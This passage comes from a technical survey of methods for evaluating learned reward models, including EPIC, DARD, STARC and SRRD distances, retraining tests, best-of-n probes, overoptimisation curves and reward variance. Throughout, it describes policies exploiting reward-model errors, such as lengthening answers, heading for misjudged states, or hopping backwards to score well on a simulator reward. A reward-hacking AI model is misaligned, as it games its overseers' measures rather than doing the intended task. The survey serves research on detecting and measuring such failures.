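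The distances also predicted policy quality in the unseen maze, where a policy from the original maze would run into the wall. With mixed behaviour, the two models with distances below 0.06 produced good policies and the three with distances of about 0.4 or more produced bad ones. The distance was less useful within those two groups. The preference model was further from the true reward than the model trained on true rewards, yet its policies did better in the unseen maze. These results show that EPIC can separate good models from bad ones, but five reward functions in two clear groups provide little evidence about whether it can rank two good ones.

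Testing in several environments can also reveal differences between rewards that don't show up in a single environment. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards for a small grid that have the same best policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, one of them makes it worthwhile to take a longer route away from a cliff. Training policies only in the grid without slipping would make the two rewards look equivalent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

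A simpler measure would be the correlation between episodes' total true and predicted rewards. This works if all episodes start in the same state, but otherwise shaping adds a different amount to each total. In one of the team's tests, this gave two equivalent rewards a distance of 0.56.

### Transitions that cannot occur

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so its averages include transitions between any two states, even impossible ones such as a home robot crossing the house in a single step. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that a learned reward model was not trained on such transitions, so its scores for them are arbitrary and can distort the EPIC distance.

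Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to draw states that could actually follow:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Here S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ is one that could follow s′. The last term can still pair states that don't follow each other, but they are close together. The Pearson distance is computed as in EPIC.

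Wulfe and colleagues compared the distances in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls an agent has to avoid moving obstacles, and in Reacher a robot arm has to touch a target. The table uses transitions from a random policy.

| Environment and reward function | EPIC | DARD | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls: correct where possible, noise elsewhere | 0.642 | 0.000 | 12.2 |
| Balls: trained on shaped true rewards | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
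| Balls: trained on preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher: correct where possible, noise elsewhere | 0.529 | 0.000 | 83.4 |
| Reacher: trained on shaped true rewards | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher: trained on preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC made two good reward models look almost unrelated to the true reward. In Reacher, it ranked the learned model that produced a far better policy below the other one. DARD ranked the two correctly, but by a small margin given the difference in returns.

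A control experiment supports the explanation that impossible transitions caused most of the error. When the team trained a reward model on randomly combined states, so that it also saw impossible transitions, its EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls was only 0.014.

DARD needs a model of how the environment behaves, although a model learned from data gave similar results in most of the tests. It also assumes the environment will stay the same. If a wall may move or a robot may get a stronger motor, transitions that are impossible today could matter later, and EPIC's wider comparison becomes an advantage. DARD also works poorly where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as in a robot simulation with very short time steps, because it then mostly compares noise. Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in the same maze where EPIC had done well.

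Skalse and colleagues went further with a family of distances called STARC, which also depend on the environment. One version replaces each reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V(s) is the total reward that some fixed policy would collect from s, and the average is over the states that could follow. This removes shaping, and also differences that average out by chance. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, for example, paying 1 for both is equivalent to paying 2 for one and nothing for the other.

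"STARC: A General Framework for Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" proves that STARC distances give both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret for any pair of policies. EPIC gives neither under the paper's definition, since its guarantee covers only optimal policies, which training rarely produces. The disadvantage of STARC distances is that they require the value function V, and computing V in a large environment can take about as much work as training a policy.

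### Comparing rewards from sparse samples

EPIC's averages cause a different problem when testers have only recorded data. EPIC requires rewards for transitions between all pairs of states in the sample. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a grid with 100 cells, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. An agent that can only step to a neighbouring cell will make fewer than 400 of them. The usual way to estimate EPIC is to add up the available rewards and divide by the number required, which in effect counts every missing reward as zero.

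They measured how missing transitions affect EPIC's canonical reward in an environment with eight states and one action. Every transition had a true reward of 1, plus shaping with random potentials of up to 20. The canonical reward should have been the same in all 1,000 trials, regardless of the potentials. It was the same when the sample included every transition, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with 33% of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. EPIC had therefore failed to remove some of the shaping.

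Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) averages over transitions that follow the pattern of the sample, then adds four more terms to cancel the shaping that remains. They also proved limits on how much shaping can remain relative to the size of the reward. SRRD's limit is half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's. However, the proof divides by the largest value each formula could produce. SRRD has eight terms and DARD has four, so SRRD's largest value is twice as high, which may explain why its limit is half of DARD's.

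In experiments on 20 × 20 grids, the team drew samples from two equivalent reward functions, so the correct distance was zero. SRRD came closest to zero at low coverage. When agents could move only to adjacent cells, EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation with no correction for shaping.

A measure that always returned zero would pass this experiment, so the team also used the distances to identify which agent a reward function belonged to, in seven domains ranging from grids to hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and than DARD in 24. But many of the gains were only a few percentage points, and none of these experiments tested whether a smaller distance means a better policy.

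SRRD also requires more computation than EPIC. With batches of 1,000 transitions and 1,000 state-action pairs, EPIC needs on the order of a million reward evaluations, while SRRD and DARD need about a billion.

Testers with a simulator can avoid much of this problem because they can query both the reward model and the true reward on any transition. SRRD is more useful for logs that record rewards only for the transitions that occurred.

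### Whether distance predicts the outcome of training

EPIC remains in use. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to show that fine-tuning brought image-based reward models closer to the true reward. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses it to score predictions of an agent's progress towards a goal. In that paper, the reward depends only on the state, and the EPIC distance reduces to the Pearson distance between the raw rewards. The benchmark computes this distance within each trajectory and averages the results, so adding a different constant to each trajectory's predicted rewards would not change the average, even though it could make a bad trajectory score above a good one.

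The latest evidence suggests that a reward function's distance from the true reward is a poor predictor of how well the trained policy scores. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied reward functions that language models wrote as code for simulated robots and revised over five rounds. On ten manipulation tasks, the best functions had an average distance of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the simulator's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random functions. But the rank correlation between distance and the trained policy's score was −0.08 on those tasks and +0.08 on four others, mostly locomotion, so choosing the closest function would have been no better than choosing at random.

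Several features of the study probably made prediction harder. The researchers compared only the best function from each round, so the worst ones were already gone. They drew transitions from a competent policy, and Mirage looked perfect under that kind of coverage. EPIC also ignores shaping by design, but shaping affects how quickly a policy learns, and these policies had limited training steps. The result fits the maze results, where distance separated good reward functions from bad ones but did not reliably rank the good ones.

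The study also found that a simulator's own reward may not match what its designers want. On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the two raters judged all nine unnatural. A script that made the robot hop while facing backwards scored about as well. A reward model with a distance of zero from such a reward would have the same fault.

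### Training a new policy on the finished reward model

In many experiments, the reward model and the policy learn together. The policy acts, people or a program compare clips of its behaviour, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains on the updated rewards. Researchers then report how well that policy performs. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, argue that this measure can hide a bad reward model. The policy learned while the reward model was still being corrected, so its success doesn't show that a new policy could learn the task from the final version alone.

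For example, the policies trained alongside the AIRL models in the maze had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as those of policies trained on the true reward. But new policies trained on the finished models had returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

McKinney and colleagues tested this with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. For each reward model, they generated 2,000 comparisons from the true reward. They varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps. Then they froze the reward model, trained a new policy on it from random initial weights, and measured the new policy's true reward. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and five new policies on each.

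Longer training made the original policies better and the new ones worse. A researcher who looked only at the original policies would have chosen the settings that produced the worst reward models.

The clips used in the comparisons may explain this. With 8 million steps, the original policy soon became good, so most of the clips showed good running. With 1 million, the clips ranged from poor to good. A new policy begins by flailing, and a reward model trained on few clips of this may give it no useful guidance. This is a hypothesis, since the team didn't train reward models on deliberately rebalanced clips. In a small grid world, more training didn't have the same effect on new policies, although the reward model's EPIC distance rose after 400,000 steps.

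Another of their experiments shows that a new policy can reach states where the reward model is wrong, even if the original policy never did. A grid has two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policy spends most of its time there, so the reward model learns little about the outer room and sometimes gives a cell there a very high score by accident. Some new policies headed for those cells and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models solved the problem in this environment, because the models rarely made the same accidental error. Averaging made almost no difference to the original policies, so testing only those would have missed the improvement.

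#### Using retraining as a test

The procedure needs a control, because a new policy can also fail when the reward model is fine. Testers can

1. freeze the reward model,
2. train several new policies on it from different random starts,
3. train the same number on the true reward with the same settings, and
4. compare the true returns of both groups with that of the original policy.

If the policies trained on the true reward succeed and those trained on the learned reward fail, the reward model is probably at fault. If both groups fail, the problem is more likely the learning algorithm or its settings. Testers should report each run as well as the average, since in the two-room grid some new policies beat the original while almost as many failed. States where a failed policy earned a high predicted reward but a low true one are also worth saving for a fixed test set.

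Retraining takes a lot of compute, and a good result applies only to the environment tested. Gleave and colleagues imagine an agent that can reach states A, B and C, which its user prefers in that order. If the reward model ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) avoids policy training because it takes many resources and finding an optimal policy is intractable in the long tasks it studies. Instead, it measures how well the reward model and the true reward agree in ranking a diverse set of trajectories, including those that no optimal policy would choose. But a fixed set of trajectories may omit strange behaviour that a new policy would discover, so it is better to combine this test with policy training.

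### Two common measures in robotics

Robotics researchers often assume that a user's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the length of a route and the smoothness of the ride. Learning the reward then means estimating the weights. When the users are simulated, researchers know the true weights and mostly use one of two kinds of measure to test the estimate. Parameter-based measures compare the estimated weights with the true ones. An example is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. For reward-based measures, researchers plan the best route under the estimated weights and calculate how much true reward it earns.

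Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, show that both can mislead. Their example is a vehicle whose user cares equally about a short route and a smooth one, so the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). Two estimates, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), each have an alignment of 0.98. On one route, the best possible true reward is −5.84. The plan for (0.4, 0.6) earns −5.92 and the plan for (0.6, 0.4) earns −6.36, so estimates with equal alignment can lead to different true rewards. On a route to another destination, the order reverses. The plan for (0.6, 0.4) earns −3.39, the best possible, and the other earns −3.56.

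They also proved that the loss of true reward can be arbitrarily large unless the alignment is exactly 1. An estimate that works almost perfectly in one environment can lead to almost no reward in another.

Worst cases may be rare, so the researchers also simulated three tasks: a vehicle navigating among people, a car driving on a road, and a robot arm serving drinks. Alignment had an average correlation of only 0.41 to 0.45 with the true reward earned. The correlation between rewards in a training environment and in test environments was 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. Reward in the training environment is therefore sometimes quite a dependable predictor of reward in test environments, but nobody could have known for which task without trying several environments.

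The estimates in these simulations were random weights, not the output of a learning algorithm. Learned weights would probably be closer to the true ones, and the correlations among them might be higher or lower. In either case, evaluators should test the resulting behaviour, and in more than one environment. This also applies to retraining, which is a reward-based measure.

### Checking a reward model against ranked policies

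Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (2026), propose a test that, unlike all of these, never needs the true reward. It starts from pairs of trajectories with the same starting state, one preferred and one rejected, and builds a series of policies that should get steadily better.

The method assumes that the preferred trajectories come from an expert whose behaviour is optimal. From these it estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that would follow if someone took action a in state s and the expert then took over. The first policy in the series imitates the rejected trajectories. Each later one shifts towards actions with a higher estimated value:

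new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × exp(Â(s, a)/α).

Â(s, a) estimates how much better action a is than the old policy's average action in state s, and α sets the size of the shift. If the estimates are exact, each policy in the series is better than the one before, and the last matches the expert.

Testers then run all the policies from the same starting states and add up the rewards that the reward model predicts for each policy. The score, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), is the average rank correlation between these totals and the known order. A score of 1 means the reward model puts the policies in the right order. Rescaling and shaping don't affect the score.

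Wang and colleagues tried it on five reward functions of known quality, in HalfCheetah and in a grid world where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door. They compared it with TAC, which measures agreement with the original pairs of trajectories.

| Reward function | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, key and door | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
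| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random reward | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

TAC gave the maximum score to every function except the useless one, because telling an expert from a mediocre policy was too easy. Ranking a whole series of policies is harder and revealed the unwanted bonuses. The last row is odd, since one would expect an uninformative reward to score near 0. In the key-and-door task, this is probably because better policies finish sooner and so collect a constant reward for fewer steps. The random reward in HalfCheetah may have ranked the policies backwards by chance.

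The method depends on the estimate of Q, which can be poor when there are few trajectories or the "expert" makes mistakes. The policies also all lie between the rejected behaviour and the expert's, so a reward like Mirage, which is wrong only in a place that neither visits, could get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score is valid only for the situations the trajectories cover. They also didn't train policies on the five reward functions to see whether PPAC predicted the results. For now, a low score is a good reason to reject a reward model before training a policy on it, but a model with a high score still has to be tested by training one.

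## Checking test results against trained policies

A test can guide the choice of a reward model only if the models that score well on it also produce good policies. To check this, testers have to optimise policies against several reward models and compare how well the policies perform with the reward models' test scores.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Before 2022, several teams had seen language models get worse when optimised against a reward model for too long. Nobody had measured the pattern carefully, because that would have taken too many human labels. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used most of them to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each small model and tracked the large model's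 score for that policy, which they treated as the true reward.

They measured the distance d between the new policy and the original as the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in true reward followed two curves:

best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

Here α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how soon the reward model's errors cancel that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The team chose this curve using results for n up to 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

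Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline came later. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues blame the decline mainly on responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, because independent, normally distributed noise only slows the gain.

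Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the rise and fall with open models, and also tried training data with 25% of the labels wrong. They trained five copies of each reward model, differing only in random seed. When they used the lowest of the five scores as the reward, best-of-n sampling no longer showed a decline. At least some of the harmful overestimates must therefore have been specific to individual copies, and testers can look for such errors where the copies disagree.

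### The best-of-n probe

Best-of-n sampling also provides a test that takes little compute, because it needs no training. As in Preference Proxy Evaluations, testers draw n responses to each prompt and check whether the true reward of the response the reward model scores highest keeps rising as n grows.

The same N responses can be used for every n. If they are sorted from lowest to highest predicted reward, response i has the highest predicted reward in a random subset of size n with probability C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose four responses, in order of predicted reward, have true rewards of 1, 3, 6 and 2.

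| n | Chance that each response wins | Average true reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 3.5 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2.0 | 0.64 |

The true reward peaks at n = 2 and then falls, because the reward model scores the last response too highly. On a single prompt this could easily happen by chance, so testers average the curves over several hundred prompts.

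The KL divergence in the last column depends only on n, provided no two responses tie. Let u be the share of the policy's responses that score lower than a given one. Best-of-n sampling makes that response more likely by a factor of n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen responses. For them, log u averages −1/n, so the result is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

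At n = 32 this is 3.47 − 0.97 = 2.5 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

Coste and colleagues sampled up to n = 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors. At the same rate, n = 32 would take about two hours. Human labels can cost more than computing, but testers can limit labelling to the responses the reward model chooses at a few values of n, such as 1, 4 and 32.

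A drop in true reward before n = 32 is a good reason to reject a reward model. A curve that is still rising at that point is weaker evidence in the model's favor, because the shift grows only with the logarithm of n and is just 8.4 nats even at n = 12,500. Reinforcement learning can also make responses common that would almost never appear in 32 draws.

The KL divergence is also a poor guide to how far the result carries over. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to produce the same gain or decline in true reward. The two methods looked more alike when the team plotted true reward against predicted reward, so that plot is better for comparing them.

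### Adding the trained policy's outputs

A more demanding test uses responses from a policy that has already trained on the reward model. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, consider full retraining of the reward model at every step too expensive, but testing it at a few points in training is much cheaper. Testers can

1. train a policy on the frozen reward model and save it at regular intervals,
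2. sample responses from each saved version to prompts set aside for testing,
3. have people compare these responses with each other and with the original policy's, without knowing which version wrote them, and
4. report accuracy for each version as a separate class.

The test set needs both pairs of responses from the same version of the policy and pairs that compare an early version with a late one. Huang and colleagues observed that responses to the same prompt become more alike late in training, and that their reward model often gave them nearly identical scores. Accuracy on pairs from a late version may therefore fall simply because the responses in each pair are more alike. If the reward model scores late responses higher than early ones and people don't prefer them, that is direct evidence of overoptimisation.

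The developer can then collect similar cases for training, improve the reward model and train a new policy. That policy may expose different errors in the reward model, so the developer has to repeat the test with the new policy's outputs. The old cases should stay in the test set, since fixing one error can bring back an earlier one.

Gao and colleagues' curve gives a rough idea of how much the repetition could help. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the final true reward is βd log k higher than after a single round, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.69βd. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up.

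### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the outcome of optimising a policy against it. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-instruct-8B on the same public preference data, each with a different share of the labels flipped. Each model served as the true reward for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. They measured accuracy on RewardBench and optimised the same Llama model on the benchmark's 2,733 distinct prompts, with best-of-1,280 sampling and with PPO.

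The outcome was the share of the possible gain that the policy achieved:

The improvement in true reward from optimising the reward model can be expressed as a fraction of the improvement from optimising the true reward directly: (true reward after optimising the reward model − true reward at the start) / (true reward after optimising the true reward − true reward at the start).

If the policy starts at 2, reaches 6 with the true reward and 5 with the reward model, the share is 3/4.

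The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results. The team also ranked the nine policies for each true reward and averaged 1/rank for the policy whose reward model was most accurate. The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. It would be 0.5 if that policy always ranked second, and about 0.31 if the reward model were picked at random.

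These are probably favourable conditions, since the ten models differed mainly in how noisy their labels were. The correlation was much lower among models trained on different amounts of the same data, possibly because their accuracies were so close. The PPO figure is also unstable, so differences of 0.1 between PPO correlations mean little. The main experiment gave 0.61 and a follow-up gave 0.48, although both used the same reward models and no KL penalty.

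#### Which prompts and responses to test

Wen and colleagues also measured accuracy and outcome separately for five categories of prompt. The table shows how well accuracy in each category predicted the outcome in that category, and which other category's accuracy predicted it best.

| Outcome on | Best-of-n, same category | Best-of-n, best other category | PPO, same category | PPO, best other category |
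|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.68 (hard chat) | 0.35 | 0.61 (safety) |
| Hard chat | 0.68 | 0.66 (safety) | 0.48 | 0.58 (safety) |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.65 (safety) | 0.53 | 0.46 (safety) |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.34 (hard chat) | 0.15 | 0.31 (safety) |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.71 (hard chat) | 0.53 | 0.52 (hard chat) |

With best-of-n sampling, someone who cares about mathematics should test the reward model on mathematics. But after PPO training, accuracy on mathematics predicted almost nothing about the policy's performance, even on mathematics. The team suggests this is because PPO trains one policy on all kinds of prompt, so a reward model's errors on chat could change how the policy answers mathematics problems. Rewording the test prompts also weakened the correlation between accuracy and performance for PPO, but hardly affected it for best-of-n.

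The quality of the test responses mattered more than which language model wrote them. For best-of-n, the most predictive pairs combined a middling response with a poor one. For PPO, they combined a very good response with a middling one. This makes sense, since PPO moves the policy towards responses that best-of-n rarely finds. A test set for reinforcement learning therefore needs many pairs of the second kind, which are also the hardest to label.

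#### More responses per prompt

Raising the number of responses per prompt from two to five increased the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. With five responses, various ranking measures did about equally well, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.69. Expected calibration error was nearly useless, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

When the team kept the total number of responses fixed, having more responses per prompt was generally better than having more prompts. Comparisons on the same prompt give overlapping information, as noted earlier, but adding responses to a prompt produces many more of them. Five responses to one prompt form ten pairs, while two responses to each of five prompts form only five. When the number of comparisons for people to label was fixed instead, the advantage shrank quickly for best-of-n and disappeared for PPO. Extra responses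 are therefore much more useful when a program assigns the labels than when people do.

### What accuracy would imply if errors were random

Wen and colleagues also worked out how accuracy and overoptimisation would be related if a reward model's only fault were independent random error. The predicted reward is then the true reward plus the error, both normally distributed. Here, "signal" means the standard deviation of the true reward, and "noise" means the standard deviation of the error.

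For a pair of responses, let X be the difference in true reward and Y the difference in noise, each divided by its own standard deviation. The point (X, Y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The reward model misorders the pair if the noise difference has the opposite sign to the true difference and is larger. The points where this happens fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(noise/signal). Dividing both wedges by the full circle, 2π, gives the error rate, so

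accuracy = 1 − arctan(noise/signal) / π.

The team solved this relationship numerically, but the closed form is easier to use. When noise and signal are equal, the arctangent is π/4 and the accuracy is 75%.

The true gain from selecting for high scores is a fixed share of the predicted gain:

true gain / predicted gain = signal² / (signal² + noise²).

With equal noise and signal, half the predicted gain is real. With best-of-n sampling, the policy still achieves about 71% (the square root of one half) of the gain it could have made without noise. This share is higher because noise also inflates the predicted gain.

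| Accuracy | Noise / signal | True gain / predicted gain | True gain / possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.16 | 98% | 99% |
| 90% | 0.32 | 90% | 95% |
| 75% | 1.00 | 50% | 71% |
| 60% | 3.08 | 10% | 31% |

If this explanation were complete, testers would only need to measure accuracy. Two reward models with the same accuracy would give the same result, and even a model with 60% accuracy would never make the policy worse.

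Real reward models don't behave this way. In Wen and colleagues' best-of-n results, some combinations fell far from the predicted curve. When the model trained on unflipped labels served as the true reward, the true reward barely declined with further optimisation. When a model with 15% of its labels flipped was used instead, the true reward fell for nearly all the others, although the accuracies were similar.

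One reason is that real errors depend on the response's content. A reward model that overrates long answers makes the same mistake on all of them, so selection can steadily push the policy toward longer answers. Errors may also occasionally be huge, which a normal distribution practically rules out. Training also changes the ratio of noise to signal, because true rewards vary less as the policy's responses become more alike. If the spread of true rewards halves and the noise stays the same, accuracy falls from 75% to 65% without any change in the reward model.

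### Reward variance

Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are, but reinforcement learning depends on those differences. If a reward model scores a policy's responses 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, it may rank them perfectly, but the scores give the policy little training signal to favor one over another.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define reward variance as the variance of the predicted reward over the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3). Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

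To test this, the team trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models, using the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They made one of the several models by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. They trained the others on different mixes of the policy's own responses and responses from other sources. They put all scores on a common scale because doubling every score would otherwise quadruple the variance.

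| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on other responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True order, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. In the first few passes through the data, training on one learned model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward directly. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

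The negative correlation for accuracy is partly a product of the design. The published rank correlations are consistent with a comparison of only six models, one of which the team built to be accurate and slow. The advantage of high variance is also temporary. With longer training on a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

The table also qualifies Wen and colleagues' finding that it hardly matters who wrote the test responses. Their reward models differed in label noise, which probably reduces accuracy on every source of responses. The models in the table differed in the responses they had trained on, and a test with only other models' responses would have given high scores to some of the reward models that were worst for training. Razin and colleagues report that reward models tended to cause overoptimisation when they were accurate on other responses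 but inaccurate on the policy's own.

Which reward model is best depends on the policy being trained, because reward variance does too. Of four public reward models tested with several starting policies, none was best for every policy. The model with the highest reward variance always produced the largest rise in predicted reward, but it was too inaccurate for true reward to rise with it. In best-of-n sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate model is always optimal, even if its scores are close together.

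Testers can measure reward variance without any labels. They sample perhaps ten responses per prompt from the starting policy, score them with the reward model, and report the average variance within a prompt alongside the accuracy. A very low variance suggests that training will be slow, but a high variance doesn't by itself show that the reward model is good.

Response length during training is another warning sign that is easy to track. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. It also reports that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better policy.

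### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ask which errors actually change what a policy learns. In the simplest version of their mathematical model, each response has its own adjustable weight, and training changes the weight at a rate of

probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score).

Responses that score above the average become more likely, and the change is fastest for those the policy already writes often. This leads to three kinds of error.

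*Harmful* errors include the familiar case where a bad response gets the highest score. A bad response with a middling score can also do harm if the policy produces it often, because training may get stuck on it for a long time.

*Benign* errors have little effect. If a response deserves a score of −1 and gets −0.5, but the policy's average is 0.2, training will usually still make that response rarer. The exception is an error on a response that deserved the top score, since the policy then fails to learn that response. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes also count as benign, under a condition discussed below.

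A reward model's error is *beneficial* if it helps the policy reach the best response sooner. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The weight of the best response grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, and that of the mediocre one at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as fast. The policy therefore settles on the mediocre response first and takes a long time to leave it. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response gains weight, and the policy moves directly to it.

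Shang and colleagues proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. They saw a related effect in a real language model that had to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier at first, giving half the reward for meeting either one could lead the model to learn only the easier one.

The beneficial errors also show a limit of reward variance as a measure. In the proof, the true reward starts with a higher variance than the reward model with the error, but training on the true reward is slower. The true reward's variance collapses once the policy produces almost nothing but the mediocre response.

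#### Errors on rare responses

The claim about rare responses could seem to make much of the earlier advice on coverage unnecessary. If errors on them hardly matter, why search for them? The answer lies in the condition for the proof. To keep the policy within a distance ε of the one trained on the true reward, the misjudged responses must together have an initial probability of at most

2ε / (Δ × exp(10B²T)).

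Here Δ is the largest error, B is the largest size of the vectors that represent the responses, and T is the training time. With ε = 0.01 and Δ = B = 1, the limit is about one in a million at T = 1 and 4 in 100 billion at T = 2. Each further unit of training time divides it by about 22,000. In the example with the beneficial error, the best response needs several dozen units to take over. At T = 30 the limit is already about 10^−132, and no test could establish that errors are that rare.

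The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so rare errors may often stay harmless for much longer than it guarantees. If each response had its own weight, an overrated one with a probability of one in a million would need hundreds of thousands of units to dominate the policy's output. But language models don't learn responses separately. An error such as overrating confident dosage advice affects a vast number of responses, each improbable. The limit applies to their total probability, and learning to write one makes the others more likely.

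The result therefore supports using fewer labels for isolated odd responses when training will be short, but not ignoring a rare class of responses before a long training run.

#### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turned the first kind of benign error into a new measure. Ordinary accuracy counts a case as correct if every worse response scores below the better one. Harm-aware accuracy counts it as correct if

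highest score of a worse response < max(score of the better response, policy's average score on the prompt).

In this small example, the policy's average score is 2.0 on every prompt.

| Case | Better response | Worse response | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.0 | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.2 | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Wrong | Correct |
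| 4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | Wrong | Wrong |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, because in case 3 training would discourage both responses anyway. But if the test responses come from much weaker models than the policy, nearly all of them may score below the policy's average, and a reward model that ranks them at random would get close to 100%. Testers should also report ordinary accuracy and use test responses about as good as the policy's own.

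The team compared the measures using four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and 13 reward models. They trained each combination three times, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the gain in true reward than ordinary accuracy did, and selecting reward models by harm-aware accuracy usually lost less true reward. But every correlation was below 0.4, and some were negative.

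With 13 reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to differ clearly from zero, so none of the positive correlations is clearly above zero. The improvement is more credible because it appeared across several settings, but the measure is still far from dependable.

The team also weighted each case by how likely the policy was to write its responses, but this didn't consistently help. They conclude that rare responses are not the main reason for the weak correlations. But this was a weak test of that idea, because the team used the average probability per token. A 100-token response with a probability of 10^−50 then gets a weight of about 0.32, so very rare responses still count for a lot.

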